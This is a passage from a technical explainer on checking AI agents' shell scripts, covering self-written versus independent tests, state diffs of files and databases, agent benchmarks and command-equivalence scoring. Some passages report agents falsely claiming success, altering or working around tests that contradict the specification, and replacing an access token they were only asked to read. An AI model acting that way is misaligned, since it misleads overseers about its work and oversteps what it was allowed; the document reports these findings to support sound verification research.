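The two columns are nearly the same. Opening a new session helps little if someone pastes the faulty script into it. Tests written from both the program and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the program alone.

Prompting techniques didn't solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or review and revise their own tests. When the prompt included the program, fault detection with all three techniques was still 13 to 16 points lower than with a plain request based on the description.

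Konstantinou and colleagues think the assertions are the likely cause of the difference, though they didn't measure that directly. A test that runs the faulty case but expects the faulty answer will pass. Tests written from the description alone often used fewer inputs on which the faulty program misbehaved, yet they detected more faults. The number of tests doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it questioned its own work (7,789 against 4,374) and detected fewer faults. Coverage doesn't explain it either, because nearly all the approaches that included the description ran at least 95% of the lines.

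On MBPP, tests written from a deliberately vague description alone still beat tests written from the full description plus the faulty program, by 10.6 to 14 points.

The 14% and 25% understate what such tests catch in general, since the selection left out the easy faults. The tasks are small functions, and the models are mostly small ones that their makers have since replaced. The tests written first also came from a separate session, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of a new session. It also doesn't show what happens when a model writes the check and then the script in one conversation. In that case the check can't copy the script, but the script can still repeat the check's misreading of the task.

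### A verifier that starts afresh

Sion and April tested stronger models on larger programs, with more careful specifications. The programs were three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. The researchers wrote the first one. Models from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the other two and the faults to plant in them. The three services had 46 planted faults in total, each a single local change that the visible tests missed.

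Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Two verifiers, the same Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then wrote further tests in a fresh context. They had either the specification alone, the specification and the program, or the specification first and the program later. The detection rates are averages over the five runs. The last column shows the share of tests that wrongly rejected the reference, excluding those that failed only because of the test-runner fault described earlier.

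| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Faults detected | Detected after correcting the test runner | False alarms, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, while writing the program | 85.1% | 85.2% | 0.6% |
| Same model afresh, specification only | 90.6% | 93.9% | 1.9% |
| Same model afresh, specification and program | 93.7% | 95.2% | 1.0% |
| Same model afresh, specification first, then program | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.7% |
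| GPT-5.5 afresh, specification first, then program | 85.1% | 87.0% | 2.3% |

The gain from 85.1% to 95.4% was the main result, and Sion and April had registered the comparison before they ran it. It rests on few faults, since the fresh verifier did better on 11, the builder's tests did better on one, and the other 34 showed no difference. On the loans service, all four Claude set-ups detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

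After reading the program, the verifier that reached 95.4% also received up to six altered versions that its tests had failed to reject, and it could add tests to catch them. The builder didn't have this help. Neither did the verifier that saw only the specification, which still detected 93.9% once the test runner worked, so most of the gain seems to come from the fresh start.

These results concern incomplete checks. The builder's final programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the checks had no misreading or fault in the code to repeat. In the payments service, for example, a key that prevents duplicate payments belongs to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right every time but never tested it. Its tests missed the two planted faults of this kind in all ten trials, while the fresh verifier's tests caught them in six.

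This also explains why reading the program did harm in the other experiment but not here. A correct program can't mislead a test writer, but an agent about to check its own script doesn't know whether the script is correct.

The Claude verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults, and GPT-5.5 did better on none. Sion and April note that the experiment can't separate a difference in provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens (about 70,000 per service per run, compared with 126,000), so it may have done less checking.

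Individual tests rarely raised false alarms, but the most thorough verifier blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even with the test runner corrected. The two verifiers that worked in a single phase each did so in 6 runs. GPT-5.5 blocked none, although it had the highest share of wrong tests. Its wrong tests may have concerned behaviour that the specification leaves open, where the builder's program matched GPT-5.5's reading but the reference didn't.

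### How much a pass tells the user

Let $p$ be the share of scripts that are wrong before any check, $d$ the share of wrong scripts that the check detects, and $a$ the share of right scripts that it rejects. Among the scripts that pass, the share that is wrong is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 scripts are wrong, a check that detects 14% of them and raises no false alarms stops 14 scripts and passes 986, of which 86 (8.7%) are wrong. At 25% detection, 7.7% of the scripts that pass are wrong, and at 95%, 0.55% are. The table also includes the builder's 85% detection rate and two other starting error rates.

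| Detection | 2% of scripts wrong | 10% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 14% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 36.4% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| 85% | 0.31% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.10% | 0.55% | 3.2% |

At a 14% detection rate, a pass should barely change the user's confidence that the code did what was asked. Raising the rate to 25% improves the tests, but a pass still leaves most of the doubt.

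The 14% and 25% detection rates are for faults that models made and the researchers selected for being hard to notice, while the 85% and 95% rates are for faults planted in correct programs. The models and the quality of the specifications also differ, so the table doesn't show that a fresh context raises detection from 25% to 95%. Neither $p$ nor $d$ has been measured for an agent's everyday scripts. An operator can estimate $d$ by trying the check on altered results, as in the previous section, but the estimate will cover only the kinds of alteration someone thinks to try.

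A second check helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Two checks that each detect 25% of faults would together detect 44% if they were independent, which would lower the share of passing scripts that are wrong from 7.7% to 5.9%. If both checks miss the same faults, adding the second changes nothing.

False alarms mostly affect how far a rejection can be trusted. A check that detects 95% of wrong scripts but also rejects 8 in 15 right ones, the rate for Sion and April's most thorough verifier, would reject 95 wrong scripts and 480 right ones out of the 1,000. Only about one rejection in six would be correct. Dropping the tests that the reference fails lowers the false-alarm rate to 2 in 15, at which 44% of rejections would be correct.

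### Letting one model do both jobs

The best argument for having the same model write the script and the check is that the highest-scoring verifier in Sion and April's experiment was the builder's own model in a fresh context. The builder's own tests, written in the same session as the program, still caught 85% of the planted faults without using extra tokens. Checking in a fresh context used 67,000 to 126,000 more tokens per service, which is hard to justify for one line of shell. The builder's context may also include details found while exploring the system, such as the directory's subfolders, which a fresh verifier would have to find again.

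A good check also leaves little to the model's judgment. When the log check compares checksums of the unpacked files with checksums recorded before the run, the result depends on the files' contents. The model could still choose the wrong set of files, but it can't mistake an empty copy for a match.

However, a self-written check is least useful when the user most needs it, because a model that misreads the request will build the same misreading into both the script and the check. Asking the model to reflect on its tests didn't help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, and the models' shared failures were most common on edge cases. Sion and April's favourable results come from a strong builder given ten precise requirements per service. The builder never failed, so the results can't show how well it would have caught its own mistakes.

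An agent that controls both the script and the check can also pass by changing the check. Sion and April cite experiments in which agents modified or worked around tests that contradicted the specification. For similar reasons, standards for critical software have long required verifiers to be independent of the developers, with separate staff, methods, management and funding. Sion and April apply this to agents. They recommend that the verifier not see the builder's conversation or gain from a pass, and that the builder's process not start, configure or stop the verifier.

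Whether a model should check its own script depends on which mistakes are likely. Self-checking catches slips, such as a mistyped path or a missing file, reasonably well and takes little effort. Catching a misread request requires something from outside the conversation. Using the same model for both jobs is defensible, but because an agent can't tell beforehand which kind of mistake it has made, doing both in one conversation is a poor default for any script that deletes data.

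### What adds independence

The following table ranks measures by how many kinds of failure they help against, starting with the most. The evidence comes from different experiments, so the order of neighbouring rows is a matter of judgment.

| Measure | Shared misreading | Copied fault | Incomplete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside information | helps if it covers the disputed point | helps | helps |
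| 2. A human who settles the meaning | helps most | helps little | helps if shown what the check misses |
| 3. Writing the check before the script | no help | prevents it | may help |
| 4. A separate context | little help | helps only if the script stays out of it | helps |
| 5. A different model | helps sometimes | helps only if the script stays out of it | helps sometimes |

Outside information means facts that didn't come from the model's reading of the request, such as a user's confirmed answer, a company rule or a checksum taken before the run. It comes first because it can contradict the model. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a list of rules improved the tests more than instructions to plan or to write more tests. A record made by the operating system is better still, because it doesn't depend on any model's interpretation.

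A human ranks second only because people are slow and can't look at every run, but no one else can settle what the request meant. A person can judge one concrete case of the kind TiCoder shows, such as a log with an old name that was modified yesterday, in a few seconds, and the answer removes a whole class of mistakes that the script and the check share.

Writing the check before the script takes no extra work and makes it impossible for the model to copy from the script. If the script already exists, a session that never sees it can write the check with the same protection. Both methods work because the model writes the check without seeing the script.

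A separate context comes next because it helped the strong builder's model find cases it had overlooked, but only when the context contained the request and not the faulty script. The context should also include the user's answers from the first conversation, because otherwise the verifier has to guess at points the user has already settled.

Using a different model for the check comes last. It can help, since mixing models in the code study achieved 44% of the possible gain from voting, up from 27%. But the frontier judges from three companies shared more errors than the small open models did, and GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than a fresh copy of the builder. Hossain and colleagues found the most independent information in a mixture of frontier and small open judges, but three frontier judges voting without the small models were slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). An operator who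 can run only one verifier should pick the most capable model available, whoever made it.

For the log request, these measures take little work to combine. Before the agent writes the script, a fresh session receives the request, the user's answers and a directory listing with exact modification times, and returns the names of the files that should end up compressed. An ordinary program, already tested on altered results, compares the bytes. If the agent then writes `-mtime +30`, the fresh session's list has five files and the script handles four. The missing file is 30.5 days old, and the agent can check its age directly without relying on the list or the script.

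## Comparing the system before and after the run

A check can only test for effects that its author thought of. Comparing snapshots of the system taken before and after the run also reveals effects that nobody expected. A snapshot is a record of the system at one moment, and a state diff lists what was added, removed or changed between two snapshots. The full log check already compares snapshots of the log directory, but it accepted two of the ten altered results. One let any user overwrite a compressed copy, and the other deleted a file in the parent directory.

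The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which part of the system to record, and which properties of each item.
2. Take a snapshot.
3. Run the script and wait for everything it started to finish.
4. Take a second snapshot of the same things.
5. List what the run added, removed and changed.
6. Compare that list with the changes the request implies.

### The diff of the log directory

To catch both altered results, the snapshot has to start one level higher, at `/srv/app`, and include permissions and owners as well as contents:

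```python
import gzip, os
from hashlib import sha256
from pathlib import Path

def snapshot(root):
    state = {}
    for p in Path(root).rglob("*"):
        info = p.lstat()
        if p.is_symlink():
            content = os.readlink(p)
        elif p.is_file():
            content = sha256(p.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
        else:
            content = None                       # a directory, for example
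        state[str(p)] = (info.st_mode, info.st_uid, info.st_gid, content)
    return state

def diff(before, after):
    added = after.keys() - before.keys()
    removed = before.keys() - after.keys()
    changed = {p for p in before.keys() & after.keys()
               if before[p] != after[p]}
    return added, removed, changed

def check(before, after, old):                   # old: paths of the old logs
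    added, removed, changed = diff(before, after)
    assert removed == old
    assert added == {p + ".gz" for p in old}
    assert not changed
    for p in old:
        copy = p + ".gz"
        data = gzip.decompress(Path(copy).read_bytes())
        assert sha256(data).hexdigest() == before[p][3]
        assert after[copy][:3] == before[p][:3]  # same permissions and owner
```

As before, the set `old` comes from the modification times at the start of the run. The table shows the diff for script C and for a run that also compressed `c.log`, which is 29.5 days old.

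| | The request implies | Script C | Run that also compressed `c.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | `d.log` to `h.log` | `d.log` to `h.log` | `c.log` to `h.log` |
| Added | `d.log.gz` to `h.log.gz` | `d.log.gz` to `h.log.gz` | `c.log.gz` to `h.log.gz` |
| Changed | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Untouched logs | `a.log`, `b.log`, `c.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `c.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` |
| Verdict | | accept | reject |

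The faulty run correctly copied every old log, so a check of those five logs alone would miss the fault. The diff shows two changes outside the request: the removal of `c.log` and the addition of `c.log.gz`.

An empty `h.log.gz` gives the same three lists of file names as a real one, so the program also unpacks each copy. It rejects all ten altered results.

An agent shouldn't build the diff from its tools' replies. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns that a tool may return only "success", leave out fields it stored, or hide side effects.

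### Diffs of database tables

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the procedure to databases. Its benchmark has 224 tasks on replicas of four office services: Box (files), Slack (messages), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agent writes shell commands addressed to the real services, and the test system redirects them to the replicas. The system copies every table of the replicas' data before and after the run.

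Write $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ for the sets of rows in a table. The primary key $x.\text{pk}$ is the value that identifies a row, such as an event's number. Pysklo and colleagues define the rows added, deleted and modified as

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x.\text{pk} = x'.\text{pk} \wedge x \neq x'\},$$

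where $x$ is the old version of a row and $x'$ the new one.

Taken literally, these definitions put an edited row in all three sets. Suppose a table holds issues 1 and 2, both open. The agent closes issue 1, deletes issue 2 and creates issue 3. The closed version of issue 1 isn't identical to any earlier row, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ contains issues 1 and 3, and a check that expects exactly one new issue would fail. Counting a row as added only if its key is new, and as deleted only if its key is gone, fixes this. The log program does this, using file paths as keys.

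In one Box task, the user says there are two copies of a text about Argentina's economic crisis and asks the agent to delete the misfiled one and tag the other. The expected diff would look roughly like this:

```
deleted   file   in the root folder               count 1
updated   file   tags contain "Latin_America"     count 1
ignore    updated_at
```

Each assertion specifies a kind of change, a table, conditions on the fields and an expected count. The agent fails the task if no assertion covers a change, unless that change affects only ignored fields. An agent that tagged the right file but also deleted another would score zero.

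Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, most of them small or open. When the agents had no documentation for the services, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best, scoring 88.1 out of 100 and passing 76% of tasks. Llama 4 Scout did worst, scoring 38.0 and passing 29%. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a shared Box "hub", using a programming interface that Box introduced in July 2025. It tried a different feature, got empty replies and reported success without ever creating the hub, so it failed the task.

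Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests and the assertions, sometimes starting from data that people had prepared. Human reviewers then confirmed that an agent could carry out each task. Some of the models' failures may still come from assertions that were too strict.

### Three ways to judge a diff

The simplest way to judge the final state is to compare it with a golden end state, a correct result prepared in advance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this in Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks in which an agent follows company policy to serve a simulated customer or employee. The agent might change a hotel booking or grant access to an application. Each task has a required final state for the company's databases, and a run fails if it misses a required change or makes an extra one. In 30 tasks, the agent's final reply must also meet certain conditions.

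The tau-bench family, which simulates customer service, also judges the final database. Pysklo and colleagues say that tau-bench checks only the target state and would miss an unrelated change, while Li and colleagues say it partly checks for side effects. Whether tau-bench catches an unrelated change depends on how much of the database the comparison covers. If it covers everything, any extra change fails the run.

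A golden end state is too strict when a request has several right results. If a guest would accept either of two rooms and the golden state contains only one, the check fails an agent that books the other. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals, but an agent working for a real user has to handle the request even if it is ambiguous.

A second approach is to check only selected facts about the final state, as Terminal-Bench's tests do. This allows for different solutions but leaves everything else untested. AppWorld's tests check for both intended and unintended changes, as Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues note in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026).

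The third approach is to list the allowed changes and forbid all others, as Agent-Diff and the log program do. The table compares the three approaches on the log request. The golden end state here is a byte-for-byte snapshot of a test copy of the directory, taken after script C has run on it. The selected facts are that the five old logs are gone and that good copies of them exist.

| Run | Golden end state | Selected facts | List of allowed changes |
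|---|---|---|---|
| Script A, which does nothing | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Script C | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Script C with `gzip -9` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Script C, but `c.log` compressed too | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Script C, while the application adds a line to `a.log` | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The golden end state raises false alarms in the third and last rows. The list of allowed changes raises one in the last row, but its author can fix this by allowing new lines at the end of a recent log. A golden end state can't include the new line because nobody knows its contents in advance.

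A list of allowed changes suits most one-off requests. A golden end state, which is a copy of the system as it should look after the run, takes less work when the request specifies every value, such as a customer's new address.

### What a check of selected facts misses

Bechard and colleagues wanted to know how often agents make changes that nobody asked for. Their 729 tasks run on three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT services), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (accounts and stock). The checks test whether the requested state exists, not whether anything else changed, so the researchers audited every request that could change data.

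The audit compared terminal agents, which write their own commands, with tool-use agents, which choose from a fixed list of operations. It covered 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs with four models.

| | Terminal agents | Tool-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Writes per run | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Writes that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Duplicate records, in runs that should create one | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
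| Runs with a write when the task only asked for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

Terminal agents wrote more often mostly because they retried failed requests. Unwanted changes were rare. In one of the two runs with duplicates, the agent created two problem records, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004, when the user had asked for one. The run still passed because the check only tested whether a matching record existed. In another task, the user asked the agent only to read a GitLab access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace it, which would have stopped the old token from working.

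A nine-to-two split is weak evidence that terminal agents are less careful. If both kinds of agent were equally likely to make an unrequested write, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15.

The counts in the last two rows also cover fewer than a quarter of the terminal runs. The other runs included requests to change existing records, where an extra edit to the wrong record wouldn't appear in either count. Bechard and colleagues examined the requests that agents sent, not the state of the platform afterwards. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agent most often wrote a script that ran on the server, and a list of requests doesn't show what such a script did. The researchers left browser agents out of the comparison because, in the record of a run, a click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. A diff of the platform's database would have shown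 what changed in both cases.

They expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks, since each of their tasks involved a single platform and usually only a few requests. Their results suggest that checking selected facts is usually enough for simple jobs. It is a poor choice when one extra write could do serious damage.

### The frame problem

Rules such as "nothing else changes" were causing trouble for people who write specifications long before AI agents existed. In the 1960s, AI researchers trying to describe a robot's actions in logic had to state, for each action, which facts it left unchanged. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 50,000 statements. This is called the frame problem, and the frame condition is named after it.

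Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter studied the same difficulty in software in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995). They showed that specifications with preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to change because they lack a brief way to state that a procedure changes only what it must.

For a single script, one general statement is enough. The log specification says that every file outside the sets $O$ (the old logs) and $O'$ (their compressed copies) stays unchanged. The difficulty returns when someone adds a requirement. If a company rule says that every compression must add a line to `/srv/app/audit.log`, the request becomes impossible to satisfy, because the original frame condition forbids changing that file.

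Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter adapted a solution from AI research, which is to state the only reasons that a thing could have changed. For the logs, this gives

$$\forall p:\quad F_1(p) \neq F_0(p) \ \Rightarrow\ p \in O \cup O',$$

where $F_0(p)$ and $F_1(p)$ are the contents of the file at path $p$ before and after the run. Logically, this is the same as the earlier frame condition. But the new form is easier to extend, because the company rule just adds another reason, "or $p$ is the audit log".

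This form also matches the way a program checks a diff. The diff lists every path for which $F_1(p) \neq F_0(p)$, and the program looks for a reason for each one. If it finds none, either the script had a side effect or the specification is missing a reason. The three authors counted reminders of such omissions as an advantage of their method.

Bechard and colleagues point out that on business platforms, one write can trigger automatic rules that change other records. A list of allowed changes based only on the request will leave out those changes, so the operator also has to include the platform's own rules as valid reasons for a change.

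### Changes that are hard to interpret

Some values differ on every run, so Agent-Diff ignores fields such as `updated_at`, which the service sets itself. The log program likewise doesn't record modification times, because adding a file updates the time on its directory and every correct run would then show a change. As a result, it can't detect a script that runs `touch` on the recent logs, which delays their next compression. It's better to ignore a field only where it has to vary, so the program should record the times of files but not of directories.

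Databases also generate identifiers that nobody can predict. In one Agent-Diff task, the user wants a new calendar with two new events in it. The check has to find the calendar by name and then confirm that the events refer to its identifier. One of the events can take place whenever a certain guest is free on Saturday evening, so the check should accept any of those times, not only the one its author chose.

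**Effects outside the snapshot.** An email the agent has sent isn't in the sender's file system unless the mail program keeps a copy. Agent-Diff deliberately leaves out notifications, which the agent can't see. If an agent posts a Slack message in the wrong channel and then deletes it, the diff may be empty even if people have already read the message. To record such effects, the operator has to log outgoing requests. Bechard and colleagues suggest routing them through a local proxy, a program that forwards each request and holds the password so the agent never sees it. The proxy can log every request, including any the agent sends from its own scripts.

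A diff can include changes made by other processes, and it doesn't show which process made each change. In the *VeriEvolve* experiments on file-organising tasks, file synchronisation added duplicate files after the runs, and the researchers had to remove them before judging the results. An agent can estimate this background activity by taking two snapshots a few minutes apart without running anything in between. On the log server, this would show recent logs growing. Running the script on an isolated copy avoids the problem, but the result applies to the real system only if the copy is up to date.

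Other people's changes can also alter the right result. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents in such situations, for example by changing the location of a clinic appointment after the agent has seen the old one. A golden end state prepared before the run would contain the old location, so an agent that didn't notice the change would pass a comparison against it.

A diff compares the system's state before and after the run, so it misses anything the agent does and then undoes. If an agent refunds a customer twice and reverses one refund, the balance is the same as after a single refund. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) records events as well as the first and last states, to answer questions such as "Did money move exactly once?"

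In a small trial with two models, the event record didn't reveal any extra violations. Thirty runs finished, and 23 passed both a check of the goal alone and a check of the full set of obligations. The goal check failed the other seven. The full check failed two of those and left five unresolved because nobody had provided the clarification the task depended on. The fuller record was useful because it distinguished an agent that did something wrong from one that lacked information.

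A diff also doesn't show what the agent read. If the user says "delete the account once you've checked that no invoice is open", the diff is the same whether or not the agent checked. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example where two language-model judges scored an answer 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. Only the list of the agent's searches and downloads could show that the document was never opened.

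Taking a checksum of every file means reading every byte, which takes about 17 minutes for 500 GB at 500 MB per second, and it has to be done both before and after the run. On Linux, it is faster to record each file's size and status-change time, then read only the files where one of these differs. The system updates the status-change time whenever a file's contents or permissions change, and `touch` can't set it back. But these records can't recover the original contents of a deleted log, so the files that the script is supposed to alter still need a checksum or a backup before the run.

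Copying database tables is easy in benchmarks because the tables are tiny. Thinkingbox's five databases have 72 to 231 rows each. For a table with millions of rows, it would be better to have the database log each change.

### Tools for files and containers

Several existing tools can record file changes without reading the whole disk.

| Tool | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
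| Overlay file system | the new version of every file the run wrote, and a marker for every deletion | other disks and network folders; files that the run created and then deleted |
| Copy-on-write snapshot (ZFS, Btrfs) | the whole state of one file system at one moment | other file systems; data that a program hasn't yet written to disk |
| `docker diff` | paths added, changed or deleted since the container's creation | file contents; volumes; files created and deleted since then |

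An overlay file system puts an empty writable layer over a directory that it treats as read-only. The script appears to work on the directory itself, but every change goes into the new layer. The layer is empty after script A and contains only five deletion markers after script B. The real logs are still in the directory, so the operator can decide whether to keep the changes. If a program opens an existing file to add one line, the overlay copies the whole file into the layer, so the layer may contain large files that hardly changed.

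A copy-on-write file system keeps the old data blocks and writes new data elsewhere, so taking a snapshot is almost immediate, whatever the size of the disk, and uses extra space only as files change. On ZFS, `zfs diff` lists the paths that changed. The command doesn't show whether the new contents are right, but the snapshot still has the old version of each file for comparison.

`docker diff` is the easiest of the three to misread. It compares a container with the image it started from, not with its state just before the script ran. The acceptance tests described earlier create the sample logs inside a running container. If script B then deletes the old ones, `docker diff` lists the recent logs as additions and doesn't show the deleted ones. Putting the sample logs into the image fixes this. On a real server, the log directory is often a volume, which is storage that Docker keeps outside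 the container's files. `docker diff` doesn't cover volumes, so it would show no deletions there even if a script had emptied the directory.

None of these tools records running processes or changes on other machines. If the script leaves a job running in the background, they also miss any files the job writes after the second snapshot.

### Verdicts on repeated runs

A diff covers a single run, and the next run of the same request may turn out differently. Li and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times per model, always from the same starting state.

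| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, Claude Opus 5 would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so it is dependable on some tasks and fails often or always on others. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of tasks at least once, and the verdict differed between runs on about 78% of them. A single pass on one of those tasks is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

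An agent can have a stable average success rate and still be inconsistent across versions of the same task. When Bechard and colleagues repeated two of their evaluations three times, the overall success rate varied with a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. They also looked at 33 types of ServiceNow task, each with ten versions that differed only in details such as names and values. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded on 78.7% of the tasks but completed all ten versions for only 40.6% of the types. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 73.3% of the tasks and completed all ten versions for 9.1% of the types.

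If the user wants the logs compressed every month, the agent should save the script that passed and run it again rather than write a new one each time. Each run still needs its own snapshots before and after, because the directory will change even though the script doesn't.

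## Comparing a shell command with a reference command

Sometimes a trusted command already exists for the request and can serve as the reference. A benchmark stores one with each task. A regression suite, a set of tests that check whether changes have broken working software, keeps the last approved version. A user who wants an agent to rewrite an old maintenance script still has the old script. The check can then judge whether the new command does the same job as the reference.

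### Why comparing the text fails

Comparing the two commands as text produces many false alarms. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) gives three commands that all list every file under a folder, one using `tree`, one `ls -R` and one `find`. Nearly identical commands can also behave differently. Changing one character, from `-mmin +43200` to `-mmin -43200`, selects the recent logs instead of the old ones.

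No program can decide in every case whether two commands are equivalent. Let `p` be any program that changes nothing on the system, and compare these two commands:

```
p > /dev/null; echo done
echo done
```

The first command prints "done" only if `p` eventually stops, so the two commands are equivalent exactly when `p` stops. A procedure that could decide whether any two commands are equivalent could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Many pairs are still easy to judge, but a general check has to rely on evidence such as test runs.

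### Scoring commands by resemblance

Early researchers avoided running the commands. *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents 9,305 pairs of a one-line Bash command, which freelancers collected from websites, and an English description. Many requests have several right answers, but the dataset has an average of only 1.09 commands per description, so matching against it would reject many correct commands. Three freelancers therefore judged each command that a model wrote, and the majority decided whether it was correct.

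Lin and colleagues reported two scores, one that required the whole command to be right and one that ignored arguments such as file names and numbers. Their best model for whole commands got 36% right, and 49% when arguments were ignored. Human judging was so expensive that they compared all seven models on only 100 requests. They found that BLEU, a standard measure in machine translation that counts shared word sequences, did not capture whether two commands do the same thing. They did not run the commands, leaving that to future work.

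The NLC2CMD competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, needed an automatic score. Its rule compares the programs in the two commands in order. A wrong program scores -1. If the program is right, the score depends on its flags, which are options such as `-name`:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2\,|F_p \cap F_r| - |F_p \cup F_r|}{\max(|F_p|, |F_r|)}\right),$$

where $F_p$ is the set of flags in the model's command and $F_r$ the set in the reference. The rule averages this over the programs, multiplies by the model's stated confidence, and ignores arguments.

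Suppose the reference is `find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200`, which lists the logs older than 30 days. The table shows the scores, at full confidence, of three candidates that differ from it only in the last condition.

| Last condition | Logs it lists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `-mmin +4320` | wrong: everything older than 3 days | 1 |
| `-mtime +30` | wrong: misses the 30.5-day-old log | 0.5 |
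| `-mtime +29` | right | 0.5 |

The worst candidate gets full marks, and the score can't distinguish the other two. A correct command that used another program would score -1.

The organisers chose this rule because they could apply it within the competition's timetable, and because a user can often fill in the arguments. The winning team scored 0.532. A much simpler method, which found the most similar descriptions in the training data and returned their commands, scored 0.472. Each model could submit several commands, and an early version of the rule had a loophole that let a model avoid a negative score by including one with zero confidence.

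### Running both commands and judging the outputs

InterCode, a benchmark from 2023, ran the model's command and the reference command in identical containers, then compared the file changes, checksums of the file contents, and the printed output. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, checked InterCode's 224 pairs of requests and reference commands by hand. They found errors in 102 pairs and another 11 that were duplicates. In 67 pairs, the reference command was wrong. They also found that the script for resetting the containers left the two with different folder structures, so even identical commands could give different results.

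Comparing the printed text caused further false alarms. For the request "Print the disk usage of the current directory", `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` give the same information in different units. Westenfelder and colleagues therefore gave a language model the request, both commands and their outputs, and had it judge whether the second command accomplishes the task.

To measure the accuracy of this judgement, they wrote two correct commands for each of 300 requests, which gave 300 equivalent pairs. They made 300 non-equivalent pairs by shifting the second column of commands by ten rows, so that each command was paired with one written for another request. The table shows how each method did when given only the commands and when also given their outputs. Guessing would be right on half the pairs.

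| Method | Accuracy, commands only | Accuracy, with outputs | Equivalent pairs recognised, commands only | Equivalent pairs recognised, with outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 69% | not tested | 39% | not tested |
| NLC2CMD rule | 60% | not tested | 20% | not tested |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 73% | 82% | 46% | 65% |
| mxbai-embed (a text-similarity model) | 85% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 82% | 5% | 74% |
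| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 80% | 37% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 95% | 51% | 91% |

Every method tested both with and without the outputs was more accurate with them. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. GPT-4 with outputs rejected about 27 of the 300 equivalent pairs and accepted about three of the non-equivalent ones.

The low rate of false passes is less impressive than it looks, because the non-equivalent pairs were easy to tell apart. A command that reports disk usage rarely resembles one that changes a file's owner. The experiment had no pairs like `-mtime +30` and `-mmin +43200`, where both commands are meant to do the same job but one has a detail wrong. Agents are more likely to make that kind of mistake. The judge models are also old, and a current one might do better on both kinds of pair.

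### Choosing test files that separate two commands

Running two commands shows only how they behave on the files in the test folder. Because `-mtime` drops fractions of a day, `-mtime +30` matches only files at least 31 days old, while `-mmin +43200` matches files more than 30 days old. The table shows which of the eight logs each condition matches.

| Age in days | 2 | 12 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 45 | 90 | 400 | Total |
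|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole days counted by `-mtime` | 2 | 12 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 45 | 90 | 400 | |
| `-mtime +30` | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| `-mtime +29` | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| `-mmin +43200` | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

Without the 30.5-day-old log, all three conditions match the same four files, and the comparison passes the faulty command.

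In general, let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of all possible files that two commands would select. A test folder $T$ separates the commands only if it contains a file that one selects and the other doesn't:

$$T \cap \big((A \setminus B) \cup (B \setminus A)\big) \neq \emptyset.$$

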